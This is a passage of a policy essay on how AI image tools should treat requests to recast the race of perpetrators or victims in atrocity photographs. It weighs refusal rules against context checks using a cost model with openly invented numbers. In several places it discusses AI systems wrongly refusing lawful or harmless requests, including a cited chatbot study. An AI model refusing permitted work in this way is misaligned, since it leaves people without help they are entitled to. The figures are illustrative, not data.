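A request doesn't always make clear whether it changes the perpetrators or the victims. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Japanese soldiers and Chinese civilians at Nanjing and types "make everyone Chinese". That would change only the soldiers, though the prompt doesn't mention them, while "make everyone Japanese" would change only the civilians. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing the history, and requests that change both sides need a further rule.

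Someone who favours separate rules could tell reviewers to check every request for every kind of harm and use role only to decide the usual remedy. That would work, but it would differ little from a single rule that treats role as a cue. The remaining argument for a strict split is a practical one. If perpetrator requests turn out to be harmful much more often, sorting by role may avoid most of the damage with little effort.

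### Guessing the purpose from a short prompt

The prompt "White slaves, New Orleans 1841, old photograph" could come from a novelist, a teacher or somebody who runs an "Irish slaves" page. It contains almost no context, so a language model that is better at using context would still have little to go on.

Models seem to respond differently when a prompt reveals where the result will be used. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave eight chatbots 64 prompts each on lawful but controversial subjects. All except DeepSeek's were more willing to produce an abstract argument than a social media post. The researchers suggest that the models may be more sensitive to requests that look like advocacy. However, the study tested text rather than images, and a user who wants a picture for Facebook can leave that purpose out of the prompt.

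Facebook had the same difficulty with slurs. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, it decided not to let its software delete many of them automatically because the software couldn't easily distinguish abuse from friendly use within a community. An AI image tool has to make such judgements about both the user's instructions and the finished picture, as the University of Chicago notes in describing a review of 14 generative AI tools. The review also found that few of the tools explain how to appeal a decision, so a novelist the system misjudges may have nowhere to complain.

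A rule against deception would be hard to apply if it depended on knowing the user's intent, so a developer can instead consider what would happen if a stranger received the picture without the prompt. The developer can check how realistic the picture is, what words are printed on it and what accusation it would illustrate. The user's purpose matters less under this approach, so an honest novelist's request will sometimes be refused.

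Another idea, from Wang and colleagues, is to give the user several options when a prompt leaves something open. When a Turkish sentence doesn't specify a doctor's sex, Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". For a vague prompt about a slave market, an image generator could similarly offer an accurate picture in the style of a photograph and an obviously fictional illustration with a white captive. This doesn't help when the user insists on a false picture that looks like a photograph.

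A single rule and separate rules are both more predictable because neither requires the developer to guess what a picture is for. Supporters of user choice argue that if the developer can't tell what a picture is for, the user should decide, because the user knows. That argument is persuasive for pictures the user keeps private, but people who later see a picture on Facebook had no part in the decision.

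### A cost comparison with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 recasting requests, half about perpetrators and half about victims. Of these, 50 of the perpetrator requests (10%) and 10 of the victim requests (2%) would produce a harmful picture. A harmful picture does 20 units of harm, and refusing a harmless request does 1.

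Allowing everything produces 60 harmful pictures, for a weighted total of 60 × 20 = 1,200. Refusing everything turns away 940 harmless requests, for a total of 940. Refusing only perpetrator requests turns away 450 harmless ones and allows ten harmful pictures of victims, for a total of 450 + (10 × 20) = 650.

If the developer checks the context of each request, the check might catch 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 5% of the others. It would then miss 12 harmful pictures and refuse 47 harmless requests. If each harmful picture counts as 20 and each wrongful refusal as 1, the total is 287.

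The table also shows the results when the harm rates are swapped, so that 2% of perpetrator requests and 10% of victim requests are harmful. The weak check catches 50% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones.

| Policy | Perpetrators 10%, victims 2% | Perpetrators 2%, victims 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Refuse everything | 940 | 940 |
| Refuse only perpetrator requests | 650 | 1,490 |
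| Refuse only victim requests | 1,490 | 650 |
| Good context check | 287 | 287 |
| Weak context check | 788 | 788 |

If the two rates were swapped, the developer should refuse requests to change the other role instead. The calculation doesn't treat changing perpetrators as worse in itself, so a developer who guessed the rates the wrong way round would do more harm than one who allowed every request.

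Refusing a whole category is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the cost of wrongful refusals. If *p* is the share of harmful requests, this means

20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

Separate rules for perpetrator and victim requests help only if more than 4.8% of one kind and less than 4.8% of the other are harmful. If 10% of perpetrator requests and 6% of victim requests were harmful, refusing both kinds would be better than refusing only one.

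The weak check is still better than refusing everything but worse than the right split by role. If wrongful refusals stay at 5%, a check has to catch about half the harmful requests to do as well as that split. This is easy for a good language model when the prompt is informative, but it might not be when the prompt is six words about an obscure massacre.

Even with the good check, it is still useful to distinguish perpetrator requests from victim requests. The check would refuse 40 harmful perpetrator requests and about 22 harmless ones, so roughly 64% of those refusals would be correct. It would also refuse 8 harmful victim requests and about 24 harmless ones, so only 25% of those refusals would be correct. A developer might therefore refuse the perpetrator requests that the check flags, but ask about the purpose of flagged victim requests before refusing them.

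The choice of rule depends as much on the figure for harm as on the quality of the software that checks context. Someone who shares Jang's worries about unnecessary refusals might object that 20 units is too high for a harmful picture. At 5 units, the total loss is 300 if everything is allowed and 500 if perpetrator requests are refused, so a developer without a context check should leave the choice to users. At 100 units, refusing everything still gives a total of 940, which is lower than the 1,247 for even the good check.

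### Where the positions part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that developers could check. They could take a sample of real requests, have historians and members of the affected groups judge what harm each picture might do, and compare how often perpetrator and victim requests were judged potentially harmful. If the rates were 3% and 2%, there would be little reason to refuse either category as a whole. If the context check missed most harmful requests, supporters of a deception rule should be willing to accept a cruder split between perpetrator and victim requests.

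Supporters of user choice and the memorials also disagree about who should bear the harm from a mistake. A wrongful refusal affects the user, who knows about it and can complain or use another tool. A harmful picture affects people who never made a request and may not find out where it came from. Supporters of user choice give more weight to the user's loss because it is certain, while most pictures will never mislead anyone. The memorials give more weight to survivors and their descendants, and to the credibility of real photographs.

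It is harder to decide how much harm erasing the victims does. Someone who cares only about false beliefs could accept a picture of Babyn Yar without Jews if every viewer read a caption saying the victims were Jews. Someone else might think the picture wrongs the dead even if it misleads nobody. On that view, a caption doesn't repair all of the harm, and there is no obvious way to quantify what remains.

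Finally, they disagree about how much a company should judge history. Both separate rules and a deception rule require someone to decide who committed a crime, who suffered it and which accusations are false. Those decisions are easy for Dachau and much harder for a war that historians still dispute. A single rule requires less judgment because the developer declines every change of race, but the developer still has to know what the people in the event looked like. User choice requires the least judgment, and its supporters would accept some false pictures to limit the company's role in judging history.
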